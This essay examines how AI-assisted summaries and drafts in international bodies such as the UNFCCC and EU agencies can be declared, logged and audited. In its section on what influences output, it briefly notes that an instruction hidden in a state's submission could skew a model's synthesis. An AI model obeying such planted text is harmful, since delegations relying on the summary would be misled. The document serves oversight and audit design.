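# Making AI contributions to international institutions transparent and auditable

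## How AI takes part in international bodies and what an audit must establish

International institutions work largely through documents. The permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepare papers. Member states send delegations to debate them, and a deliberative body (an assembly, a committee, an expert panel or a tribunal) then adopts a decision, a recommendation or a report. Staff, delegates and outside experts now use AI systems in this work to summarise, analyse and draft. Auditing an AI contribution means checking afterwards, independently and on evidence, what the system did and whether others can rely on the result.

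Most of these systems are language models. A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in answer to an instruction. It builds its answer a fragment at a time from likely continuations, usually with some randomness, so the same instruction can produce different wording each time it is given. The instructions and material that go into one answer make up the prompt, and one request together with its answer is a model call. When a staff member pastes a ten-page letter into a chat window and asks for a summary, that is one model call. Its prompt contains the request, the letter and often standing instructions that the supplier or the institution has added and the staff member never sees.

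### From submission to adoption

The UN climate talks, held under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), show how a document moves through an international body, because much of the paper trail is public. The secretariat often condenses the written submissions and reports that states and other participants send in. For example, UNFCCC's *Integration of Action for Climate Empowerment into relevant reports and communications* synthesises what states had reported on climate education and public participation. Sometimes the country chairing the main yearly meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP), writes the summary instead. At the 2025 conference in Brazil, the COP30 Presidency (2025) summarised states' submissions and its own consultations on four contested topics, and found "a high degree of convergence" in them. Such a finding shapes what comes next, and if the summary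 leaves out an objection, the state that raised it has to fight to get it back in.

According to Carbon Brief's *Tracking negotiating texts at the COP29 climate summit*, a negotiating text typically begins as loose bullet points from the two negotiators who lead that part of the talks, and later becomes formal legal language, with square brackets around whatever the parties have not yet agreed. Delegations go through it line by line until they reach consensus on the wording, as Emory University's *Student Experience at COP* describes. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the first draft of the overall deal ran to 18 pages and contained clauses that some countries had already rejected, according to The Straits Times' *First draft of COP31 deal signals tough negotiations to come*. The UNFCCC secretariat says that it published about 340 official documents for the 2025 sessions and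 that COP30 adopted 56 decisions.

Adoption matters to an auditor because a text becomes the international body's own once the body adopts it. A sentence from an AI-generated summary can pass into a bullet point, then into bracketed text, and then into a decision that doesn't show where the sentence came from.

### Four roles for AI

The UN counts its AI projects rather than the documents written with AI. Its searchable directory of AI work opened on 15 December 2025 with over 750 initiatives from more than 50 UN entities, according to *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 729 projects for 2024, up from 406 for 2023. The directory includes satellite monitoring of mining sites as well as speech-to-text for diplomatic meetings, so it does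 not show how many official papers a model has helped to write. An auditor should also not expect one office to hold the records, because the UN system is decentralised. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) found UN agencies at quite different levels of adoption.

In deliberation, AI can help staff draft texts, do analysis for delegations, stand in for absent people, or serve as a formal member with a vote.

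The drafting aid is the most ordinary of these. In November 2026, UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric told reporters that the UN uses AI in analysis and translation, but "always, always with a human in the loop" (quoted in Deen 2026, *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*). The phrase means that a person stands between the system's output and its use. In an opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, Abdellaoui (2026) doubts how much that is worth in the language services, where posts stay empty after retirements, productivity standards have risen, and fewer people answer for more machine output. Whatever one thinks of the staffing dispute, the phrase describes only an arrangement, and an auditor needs to know whether the check took place, including who reviewed the text, how much time they had, and what they changed.

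Delegations use AI to get through what other delegations have written. During COP31 The Irish Times described an app that offered to assess countries' submissions, analyse the strength of their language, identify "areas of alignment" and group the countries accordingly. The newspaper worried that unknown designers with unknown political views might nudge countries into alliances or opposing groups. This could most easily happen in the grouping step, because whether two countries are put together depends on which passages the app weighs and how much similarity it requires. A delegate who sees only the groups cannot tell how those choices were made.

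A comparable tool, NegotiateCOP, at least has known makers. German ministries and the country's development agency built it for small delegations. *Small delegations, big impact*, from the development ministry (BMZ), lists functions that identify "red lines" in countries' positions, compare those positions, and answer questions from the documents in the UNFCCC's submission portal. Small delegations need such help. A Gambian delegate negotiating alone said that an AI aid felt like having someone else in the room, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). NegotiateCOP stores no requests or interactions, which keeps a delegation's questions from leaking but also leaves no record on the site from which anyone could later reconstruct an answer that misled a delegate.

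Using AI to stand in for absent people is much more disputed. In 2025 the Centre for Policy Research of the United Nations University tested two avatars: "Ask Amina", a simulated refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla", a simulated member of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force in Sudan. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how they worked. A language model generated the answers using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. Another AI system, the "anthropologist agent", chose the documents for the collection.

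The case for such avatars is that some people are almost never heard, such as communities in conflict, the very young and the very old. Albrecht (2025), in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, calls this a "perspective deficit". Conventional opinion analysis can only measure views that people have already expressed, whereas an avatar can respond to a policy that does not exist yet. Albrecht suggests using avatars to assess needs where surveys are slow or dangerous, to train negotiators, and to hold trial dialogues between simulated opponents. But Albrecht argues that avatars should add to direct participation and never replace it, because participation is itself a right. The institution must also document where the training data came from, and the communities must know of the avatar and be able to opt out. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, adds that communities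 should have the right to approve, modify or reject the way a system portrays them, and that governance should get as much money as the tools.

When tested against real survey data, Amina correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions, which covered nutrition, refugee assistance and conflict. That is encouraging for a prototype, but an avatar that gets one answer in five wrong is a weak basis for representing anyone. The test was also possible only because somebody had already surveyed real people. Avatars look most useful where no survey can take place, and there nobody can measure their accuracy this way. For example, Albrecht found the tactics of the avatar Abdalla consistent with known behaviour of armed group leaders, but according to SCTY (2025) its responses are unvalidated, and neither avatar was an "agent" in the technical sense because neither had goals, planning or memory. UNHCR,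 the UN refugee agency, has taken up the question of accuracy in a competition that compares AI predictions of survey answers with responses from four real UN survey programmes.

The humanitarian workers and mediators who met the avatars at a workshop objected to them on grounds other than accuracy. One asked why anybody would present refugees as AI creations when millions of refugees can tell their own stories, and others feared that the avatars would play down real suffering. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* adds that the UN counts dehumanisation among the major problems refugees face. Better data would not answer these objections, because an avatar that matched every survey would still speak for people who had not chosen it. Albrecht's case therefore depends more on the opt-out and the right of approval than on the test score. An auditor of a stand-in must look for evidence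 of consent as well as of accuracy.

Formal membership is rare. One example, from outside international institutions, is SKAI, an AI system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. When an AI system has a vote, no person can discard its output before it counts, as someone still can in the other roles.

### What is particular to international bodies

Companies and ministries audit their systems too, but they usually have an owner or a minister at the top and a court that can compel disclosure. A secretariat has many principals (the parties on whose behalf it acts), and they distrust one another. At COP31, almost 200 countries sought consensus but disagreed about the content of the overarching decision, whether there should be one at all, and even when the UN's climate science panel should publish its next assessment, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week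 As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). An inspector whom one bloc trusts may be useless to another. No common court is readily available to settle the matter either, because the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and legal immunities largely shield the institution itself from national courts.

The leading AI suppliers are based in a few states, chiefly the United States and China, which are also parties to the negotiations. A delegation may reasonably wonder whether a supplier's home government can obtain the delegation's prompts. Sputnik's *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes a pilot in which the UN Development Programme and the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation will let five countries test AI applications while keeping control over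 where their data is stored. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in that story, but there is other evidence of the dependence. AzerNEWS's *UN and Google launch global AI data platform* reports that Google gave a $2 million grant, technical help and infrastructure for the UN's new statistics platform.

### The submissions example

In a hypothetical case, a secretariat receives 240 written submissions from states and other participants before a conference. It summarises them using 300 calls to a language model, of which 240 condense one submission each and 60 group and merge the results. The resulting synthesis contains 600 factual claims, such as "eleven states opposed a binding target". Staff edit the synthesis and issue it as an official document, and delegations negotiate from it.

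The technique in the example of the imaginary secretariat is already in use. Climate Policy Radar's *Future sparks* describes a two-part process in which one part generates a summary and the other evaluates it. The organization's engineers first applied the process to submissions under the UN conventions on climate, desertification and biodiversity.

There is also some evidence of how such a synthesis can go wrong. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* measured how closely official summaries on two topics in Canada's 2025 consultation on AI strategy reflected the 5,253 records that 2,861 participants submitted. On average, the summaries did better than random text of the same length, though the statistical significance of that result depended on which model measured similarity of meaning. The poorly covered records clustered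 around criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. A secretariat that looked only at the average could miss this pattern, and in the submissions example, the poorly covered submissions might be those from states that object.

### What the auditor has to find out

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes between transparency, explainability and auditability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data and its use. In the submissions example, a notice on the cover naming the model would be a start. Explainability is whether people can understand how the system reaches its results, such as why the synthesis lists a certain state among the opponents. A system is auditable if independent evaluators can assess it against set standards. This depends on documentation,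 traceable data and access to logs, and a system can be auditable without being transparent or easy to explain.

Transcripts on a United Nations website carry a notice that they come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records. The notice provides useful transparency, but a delegate who doubts a line needs the recording to check it. A secretariat could also be auditable without being transparent, if it kept every prompt and output under seal for an inspector and told the public nothing.

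United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence and deliberation* calls for "AI Decision Audit trails", meaning traceable logs of an AI system's decision-making that independent auditors regularly review. It does not settle what those logs should contain. That depends on what an auditor must be able to answer:

1. Did anyone use AI, and for which parts?
2. Which system was it?
3. On what material did it work?
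4. Is the output right?
5. What influenced it?

A finished text does not reliably show whether anyone used AI to produce it. When the first draft of COP31's cover decision came out, The Irish Times ran it through several AI detectors. One rated it 87 per cent AI-written, another 23 per cent, and two classified it as human-written. An auditor therefore depends on the people who produced a document to declare whether and how they used AI, and on records that support their declarations.

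A product name alone doesn't identify an AI system. The UN University's avatars combined faces from HeyGen, a commercial video service, with a language model, and either could change without the other. In the submissions example, if the supplier replaced the model after the 180th call, two different systems would have produced the synthesis under the same name.

An auditor uses "material" to mean everything that went into the prompts, including the standing instructions. The audit must establish whether all 240 submissions went in whole, with their annexes, or whether software cut the long ones to fit. It must also establish whether the model worked from the original Arabic or from a translation.

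Auditors can check whether the output is right by comparing its claims with the sources. Even a 2 per cent error rate would make 12 of the 600 claims wrong, and those 12 would read just like the rest. Statistics need particular care. AzerNEWS cites a UNICEF study of more than 133,000 responses from six AI models, whose average accuracy on statistical questions was 21.2 per cent. That figure does not carry over to the synthesis, because summarising a document in the prompt is a different task, but it is a reason to check any number that appears in none of the submissions. Auditors should also look for omissions, since all 600 claims could be true even if the synthesis left out forty submissions entirely.

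Influence is the hardest to establish, because it need not produce errors. A standing instruction to stress common ground, an instruction hidden in a submission, or a bias the model acquired in training can each skew a synthesis even when every claim in it is accurate. To detect this, an auditor has to change one thing and see how the output changes. For example, an auditor could run the same paragraph through the model many times, attributing it to a large donor in half the runs and to a small island state in the other half. If the model regularly describes the donor's position as "support" and the island state's as "qualified support", the name caused the difference.

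## Requiring AI use to be declared

A finished text does not reliably show whether AI helped produce it, so an audit usually starts with a declaration by whoever is responsible for the document. A rule requiring a declaration must specify who makes it, how much AI use triggers the duty, how much detail to give, and whether the declaration comes with the document or only on request. A dispute over EU research funding showed how important that last, seemingly routine choice is.

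### A rejected applicant and the experts' use of AI

A Polish company applied to the EIC Accelerator, an EU grant scheme for start-ups and small firms with innovative products, in the round that closed on 8 November 2023. An agency called EISMEA runs the scheme, which is part of the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, and outside experts review the proposals. The company got no grant and suspected that the experts had left the reviewing to AI. When EISMEA asked the experts, some acknowledged using AI, but only for ancillary tasks. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the agency explained in detail why this had not harmed the application.

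The company complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in October 2025. Her letter opening the inquiry on 4 February 2026, *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, set out the dispute. The experts had used AI to edit their reviews and to research background information. The company thought even this might have made the evaluation unfair. It also feared that experts had uploaded its business secrets to an outside system, and it wanted compensation for that. It asked for clearer rules, including on what applicants are told.

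Anjinho declined to reopen the evaluation or pursue the compensation claim. Anjinho found EISMEA's account of the scoring clear and reasonable, and thought such proposals should not generally contain confidential information without a clear marking. The inquiry dealt instead with the rules, some of which the European Commission had written. Anjinho asked EISMEA and the Commission whether evaluators had to disclose their use of AI, and whether the agency ever investigated such use on its own initiative or only after complaints.

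The rules were changing in the meantime. Generative AI first appears in the change log of the Commission's standard briefing for evaluators, *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), in March 2024, four months after the company's round had closed. The December 2025 version let experts use AI for side tasks such as collecting background information, but not for assessing proposals, and did not list keeping a record among their duties. By July 2026 the Commission had updated the code of conduct in the experts' contracts. According to *Simplification in Horizon Europe* (Vergara, 2026), a talk given in Lisbon, experts may now use AI "only for strictly ancillary purposes", must document any such use, and must hand over the documentation on request.

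The Ombudsman's office announced the outcome on 30 October 2026 in *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*. Anjinho considered the duty to document an improvement, but found it "not optimal" for the EU bodies to ask for the documentation only after a complaint. She suggested that the Commission explore how experts could record their AI use and provide the record without being asked. This was a mild measure, and the company gained nothing from it.

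The reasoning should apply beyond this case. The complaint came nearly two years after the closing date, by which time an expert who kept no notes would have had to answer from memory about chats that might no longer exist. An applicant must also suspect something before complaining, and one who sees only a fluent review has little basis for suspicion. An agency that collects records only in contested cases also never learns how AI-assisted evaluations compare with others, so it cannot notice if, for example, AI-assisted reviews score small firms lower.

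The drawback is that the agency would have to keep a statement for every review, though it would not have to read them all. The expert would complete the statement as a field in the review form before submitting, which would probably take a minute.

Applicants to Horizon Europe must already disclose which AI tools they used and how, and evaluators may not mark a proposal down because AI helped to draft it. Applicants have to declare their AI use upfront, while those who decide on the proposals have to declare theirs only if asked. If anything, the stricter rule should apply to those who decide.

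### Who should declare

An institution can make a single declaration about AI use on behalf of everyone in it. In its standing statement, *Artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman's office rules out using AI to take decisions, assess admissibility or prioritise complaints, and makes staff fully responsible for whatever they produce with AI's support. Outsiders can use such a statement to learn what to expect, but a delegate cannot use it to find out whether AI produced a particular paragraph of a document under discussion. For that, a specific person must have a duty to declare the AI use in each document.

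Authors need not all have the same duty to declare AI use. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, addressed this in a final report in autumn 2026. Two law firms have summarised its recommendations, Lewis Silkin in *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The recommendations are not yet in force, and the committee that writes the courts' procedural rules will now consider them.

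| Document | Recommended duty |
|---|---|
| Statement by a witness of fact | The witness declares that AI has not generated or influenced the substance |
| Expert report | The expert declares any AI use that generated or influenced the substance, with enough information for others to test it |
| Lawyers' written arguments | No declaration, but a named legal professional takes responsibility for the document |
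| Translation | A professional human translator certifies accuracy, whether or not AI helped |

The differences follow from what the court wants from each person. A witness contributes what they saw or did, in their own words, and the Council compares AI's influence on the substance to coaching. An expert contributes a method and a conclusion that others can test, so AI is acceptable if the other side learns enough to test the work, including the name of the tool where necessary. Everyone knows that an advocate argues for a client. The judge weighs the argument, and the advocate answers for any invented citation under existing professional rules.

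International bodies have close counterparts to all of these. A delegation's proposal is advocacy, and once submitted it is the state's position whether a diplomat or a model drafted it, so a named delegate who answers for it may be enough. A secretariat's synthesis is nearer to an expert report, because delegations rely on it as a neutral account and cannot each reread 240 submissions. Testimony from a refugee or a villager about their own life resembles a witness statement, and the audience should know if a model supplied its substance. The comparison is imperfect because a court can punish a false declaration, while most secretariats have no power to punish a delegation.

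Some legislators want openness about AI from advocates too. According to Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi*, members of the European Parliament and their assistants use AI to write amendments and questions to the Commission. Unnamed sources told the news site Rapporteur that such amendments can cite laws that do not exist, and some of them added that the Commission uses AI to answer the questions. The Parliament has since adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Update EU reports that the resolution calls on lawmakers to be transparent about their own use of AI. However, an amendment's opponents have a strong motive to check it and can find an invented law themselves, whereas nobody has the same motive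 to check a neutral summary for omissions.

Scientific assessment panels belong on the expert side of this division. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) and the UN's scientific panel on AI all derive their authority from the judgement of named specialists. Many of these specialists are working researchers who may already follow a funder's or employer's rules on AI. The Commission's guidelines for research, for example, leave researchers responsible for their output and ask them to verify what AI generates. An update to the guidelines also encourages them to tell third parties when they use AI for meeting notes, summaries or overviews of documents, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission updates guidance on generative AI use in research*. But an assessment chapter has many authors working under many such rules, so a panel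 that wants a usable declaration should collect one statement per chapter, on one form, from the lead authors. The statement should cover literature searches and summaries as well as drafting, because a search tool that misses a body of research affects the chapter even if people write all the text.

### Where to set the threshold

Almost every modern document passes through software that people might call AI, even if it is only a spellchecker. A rule covering all such software would put a declaration on almost every document, and readers would stop noticing them. The Civil Justice Council therefore avoids a technical definition of AI and looks at what the AI does. AI "generates" substantive content when it produces or modifies that content, intentionally or not. It "influences" the content when it produces none itself but affects how a person selects, analyses, develops or evaluates it.

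The second half of that test is contentious. As Lewis Silkin point out, it could cover putting raw evidence in chronological order or analysing interview transcripts, and lawyers might give up sensible uses to avoid an argument. The Council's answer is that the rules should list the activities capable of influencing content. The worry is serious for witnesses, who must declare that there was no influence at all, but less serious for a secretariat, which only has to disclose the influence and may still use AI.

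The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research on the advice of expert panels, gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable AI use by reviewers in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026). Reviewers may use AI to polish the language of a review or search for information on a topic. They may also use a secure tool to turn their own bullet points into paragraphs, if this adds no new judgement. They may not have AI summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full, even on a private computer from which nothing leaks, because understanding the whole proposal is the reviewer's job.

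These rules limit AI use rather than require its declaration, but they show how to write a workable threshold, because a reviewer can usually tell which side a task falls on. The Commission's term "ancillary" is harder to apply. Background research sounds ancillary, but if a model's output includes a false claim that a competitor already sells the product, the applicant's novelty score may fall. Experts also have a motive to describe their AI use as minor. In a 2026 English family case, an expert who described AI as an administrative tool turned out to have used it much more extensively.

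A secretariat should require a declaration whenever AI has selected, summarised, grouped, translated or worded anything that a reader will take as fact or as somebody's position. Using AI for spelling or formatting need not be declared. Documents with no declarable use should still say so, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether there was none or whether nobody filled in the form.

### How much detail: the ChatGPT link

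In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to the Ombudsman about the European Commission's reply to a request for access to documents. At least one link in the reply came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, as RTÉ reported in *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Links copied from ChatGPT often carry a short, easily overlooked tag naming the site.

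A tag of this sort is good evidence that somebody obtained the link through ChatGPT. It does not show that ChatGPT wrote the sentence around the link, or that anyone failed to check it. An official who used the chatbot as a search engine would leave the same tag. A declaration would have settled whether ChatGPT was used to write the text or only to search.

Kris Shrishak of ICCL wanted public bodies to disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, with details of the tool, even where staff had assessed the output. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission has its own GPT tool, guidelines updated that May, and "always human oversight". According to Techzine, a 2023 version of those guidelines told staff never to "cut and paste" output from online AI tools into official documents. Readers cannot tell from such a ban whether staff obeyed it.

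The complaint does not seem to have led to its own inquiry. When Anjinho presented the office's annual report for 2025, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* in The Brussels Times listed three ongoing AI inquiries. They concerned AI standards, the expert evaluators, and gaps between the EU's AI Act and a code of practice.

EU law requires less than Shrishak asks for. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, McCann FitzGerald explain that Article 50 of the AI Act contains four transparency duties that apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk. One of them covers AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. That exemption would cover most official documents.

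Review is nearly always partial, which weakens the case for exempting reviewed texts on the grounds that they are the reviewer's own. The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides*, from an earlier initiative on the Commission's own systems, observes that supervisors cannot be expected to repeat all of an AI system's reasoning, because that would cancel the gain in efficiency. One system discussed there was to summarise hundreds of thousands of public comments on EU proposals, which is the submissions example on a far larger scale. A person can read such a summary carefully and still not know what it omits.

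As a middle course for replies to the public, the Ombudsman proposed that the Commission consider telling recipients that AI assisted and whether it helped with research, drafting or both. That is a good minimum for a letter. If states will negotiate from a document, its declaration also needs to include the model and version, the parts the model worked on, the material it received, and what people checked afterwards. The prompts and outputs belong in the log, and the declaration only has to identify where the log is.

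### Estimating what goes undeclared

Statistics can help an institution estimate how many people ignore its declaration rule, but only across large numbers of documents. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined 15,919 UN press releases, along with corporate press releases, job advertisements and consumer complaints. They estimated that by late 2024 language models had generated or modified nearly 14 per cent of the text in the UN releases and up to 24 per cent in the corporate releases.

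The method rests on the fact that models favour some words more than people do. The researchers took human text from before ChatGPT's release, had a model produce comparable text, and measured how often words occurred in each. Real documents from later years are a mixture of the two. If α is the share of AI text, then for any word

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency.

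The researchers looked for the α that made the observed text as a whole most probable. To illustrate with invented numbers for a single word, suppose "underscores" appears in 2 per cent of human sentences, 12 per cent of AI sentences and 3.4 per cent of the sentences in a collection. Then α is (3.4 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 14 per cent.

A single sentence from that collection that contains "underscores" is about equally likely to have come from AI or from a person. Of every 10,000 sentences, AI wrote 1,400, and 168 of those contain the word. People wrote the other 8,600, and 172 of those contain it. The estimate for the whole collection can still be quite accurate, because errors on individual sentences average out across thousands of documents. It is also unclear from the 14 per cent figure how the AI text is distributed. One press release in seven might be entirely AI-written, or every release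 might have a few sentences polished by AI.

Commercial detectors have a problem with base rates, even though they use more than word counts and a whole document offers more evidence than one sentence. If 140 of 1,000 documents are AI-written, a detector that recognises 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 126 documents correctly and 43 wrongly, so about a quarter of its accusations will be false. Detectors also disagree with one another, as The Irish Times found when it tested the draft COP31 decision.

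The errors may also affect some writers more than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors, on average, flagged more than half of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Detectors have changed since, so the figure may no longer hold. But most delegates at an international meeting write English as a second or third language, and formulaic diplomatic prose is hard to tell from a model's. A secretariat that disciplined people based on a detector's score would risk punishing those with the least practice in English.

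So a detector's result can justify only asking an author a question. An estimate of AI use across a collection of documents is useful to whoever supervises the rule. If staff declare AI in 2 per cent of their documents while the wording suggests that 14 per cent of the text is AI-assisted, either many people are not declaring or the threshold for declaring excludes most of their AI use. The supervisor can investigate which is true without accusing anyone.

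### The objection that declaring lowers trust

Declaring AI use may reduce trust in the people who declare it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds, that did or did not disclose using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed. The effect persisted when the disclosure was worded more softly and when it was mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a loss of legitimacy, because the audience sees AI-assisted work as a departure from how such work ought to be done.

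This loss of trust is a problem for a secretariat, whose summaries are useful only if rival states accept them. It also gives individual drafters a reason not to disclose AI use. The usual reply is that, in the same experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. But that is a reason to disclose only if exposure is reasonably likely. If exposure reduced trust three times as much as disclosure (an invented ratio), anyone who put the chance of exposure below one in three could expect to lose less trust by staying silent. Many people would put it that low, because detectors work poorly.

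A better reply is that an institution should not aim for as much trust as possible. Delegations that trust a synthesis less because a model wrote it, and therefore check their own paragraph, are being sensible. The institution can make declarations informative enough for readers to adjust their trust to the work done, and can make it riskier not to declare AI use by having software log it automatically. It can also limit the penalty for declaring, as the Commission did when it told evaluators not to mark down AI-assisted proposals. These measures will not remove the effect that Schilke and Reimann measured, but they may reduce the advantage of hiding AI use.

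### A declaration for the submissions example

In the submissions example the secretariat should declare, since it issues the synthesis and delegations rely on it. The threshold is plainly met, because the model summarised and grouped the positions of states. The declaration should appear on the first page of every language version, and the secretariat should lodge the supporting records on the day of issue, without waiting for a complaint. It should also admit what nobody checked, which is the item an institution will be most tempted to leave out and the one a delegation most needs. It might read:

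> The secretariat prepared this synthesis with a language model, [name, version and supplier], between [date] and [date]. The model summarised one submission in each of 240 calls, then grouped and merged those summaries in 60 further calls. It received [number] submissions in full and [number] in shortened form (listed in the annex). For [number] submissions, it worked from translations by [person or system]. Staff edited the text. They compared [number] of its 600 factual claims with the original submissions, corrected [number], and did not check the rest. They [did / did not] check that the synthesis reflects every submission. [Name and post] is responsible for this document. The secretariat lodged the records of the model's work with [office] on the day of issue. Any participant who finds a position missing or misstated can write to [contact] and will receive an answer before negotiations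 on this text begin.

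## Keeping a log that can be examined later

An auditor can check a declaration only against records made while the model was running. The most useful record is a log that software writes automatically, with one entry for each model call. The notes that Horizon Europe's experts must now keep are weaker evidence, because the experts are describing their own conduct and may write the notes late.

A chat history is a poor substitute for a log. Several EU bodies use GPT@EC, the European Commission's in-house chat tool, including the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. In its notice on the tool, EDPS (2026) explains that users can delete their chat history at any time, and that chats marked "sensitive non-classified" are never saved in it. The person whose work is being audited therefore decides how much of the history is kept. GPT@EC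 also keeps a separate audit log with its own rules, which an auditor would need to request.

### What one entry contains

An entry should let a stranger work out what the model received, what it returned and what people then did with the answer. The table shows an invented entry from the submissions example for call 137, in which the model summarizes one state's submission.

| Field | Entry 137 | Why an auditor needs it |
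|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Call 137, sent 14 April 2027 at 09:42:17 UTC, answered at 09:42:58 | To put the calls in order and notice gaps |
| User | Staff account 0412, drafting unit | To know whom to ask |
| Model | Supplier, model name, version dated 11 February 2027 | To see whether one system produced all 300 answers |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, answer limited to 800 tokens | To know how much the answer could vary and whether the limit cut it short |
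| Standing instructions | Full text of version 6, 412 words | To find influences that the staff member never saw |
| Request | "Summarise this submission in at most 400 words and give its position on a binding target" | To see what staff asked for |
| Documents | Submission 137, French original, pages 1 to 31; the software left out a 12-page annex that exceeded the size limit | To know what the model had in front of it |
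| Tools | Terminology database, one query: "objectif contraignant", answer "binding target" | To identify material that entered during the call |
| Output | Full text, 388 words, ended normally; includes "The state opposes a binding target" | To see the model's wording before anyone changed it |
| Human edits | 16 April, account 0388 changed "opposes" to "has reservations about"; account 0231 approved this on 17 April; now in paragraph 44 | To tell the model's errors from people's |

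Suppose this state complains that paragraph 44 misreports its position. Delegates would probably blame the model, even though the model got the position right and a member of staff later softened it. In another case, staff might take the blame for a model's mistake. The secretariat needs both the original output and the edits to find out what happened. The edits belong in a second log that refers to the first, because adding them to entry 137 two days later would mean altering the entry. Most word processors can supply the history of changes, as long as somebody saves it before producing a clean copy.

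The log must hold the prompt as the model received it. A file name is not enough, because staff may later replace the file, and software often converts or shortens a document before sending it. In entry 137, the software dropped the annex. If the log recorded only "submission 137", a reader would think the model had received the whole document. If the annex contained the state's conditions for accepting a target, the reader would not understand why the summary omitted them.

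Settings are easy to overlook, but an auditor needs them to run the same call again. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text often shorter than a word. Temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next token, so a low value makes repeated answers more alike. An answer that reaches its token limit stops, possibly before the sentence containing the state's main objection.

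The model field needs a dated version as well as a product name. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), a public record of the office's trial of the tool, identifies the model only as "GPT4o". OpenAI released several dated versions under that name in 2024, so the name alone does not identify which version produced a response.

Some models produce written reasoning before they answer, and if the supplier returns it, the log entry should include it with the output. The log should also link each call to the later calls that use its output. The output of call 137, for example, goes into one of the 60 merging calls, where a sentence's meaning can change too. Without these links, an auditor who finds a wrong claim in the synthesis has to search 300 entries to find where it came from.

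GPT@EC's audit log would cover much of this. According to EDPS, for every interaction it records the user's identity and organisation, the network address, the model, the prompt, the response and the result of an automatic scan for abusive content. The notice does not list settings or later edits, but it only has to list personal data, so the Commission may record more.

### What existing rules ask for

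The UN system has a framework for a model policy on AI, which its organisations may use as they see fit. Its list of what makes a system auditable covers how the system was built more than what it produced on a particular occasion.

Records of how a system was built can help an auditor decide whether a tool suits a task, or what biases it may have picked up in training. They cannot show whether the model saw the annex to submission 137, or who changed "opposes" to "has reservations about". A secretariat that buys access to a commercial model may also be unable to get the supplier's development records, whereas it can log its own calls to the model from the first day. A list centred on development therefore mostly covers what a buyer of AI knows least about.

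Because the framework is optional, two UN bodies working on the same subject can also keep quite different records. A delegation that follows a text from one body to the other might find complete prompts logged at the first and nothing at the second. An organisation adopting the framework could fix most of this by adding a requirement to log every model call used in writing an official document, with the fields above.

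The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and monitor it after its sale and in use. These purposes concern the system in general. The Act prescribes the contents of a log for just one group, systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The last item is the closest the Article comes to requiring a record of human review.

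Under Article 19 of the AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) must keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer). Each has to keep only logs "under their control". A secretariat whose staff use a model through the supplier's website may control no logs, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

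These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and border control, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

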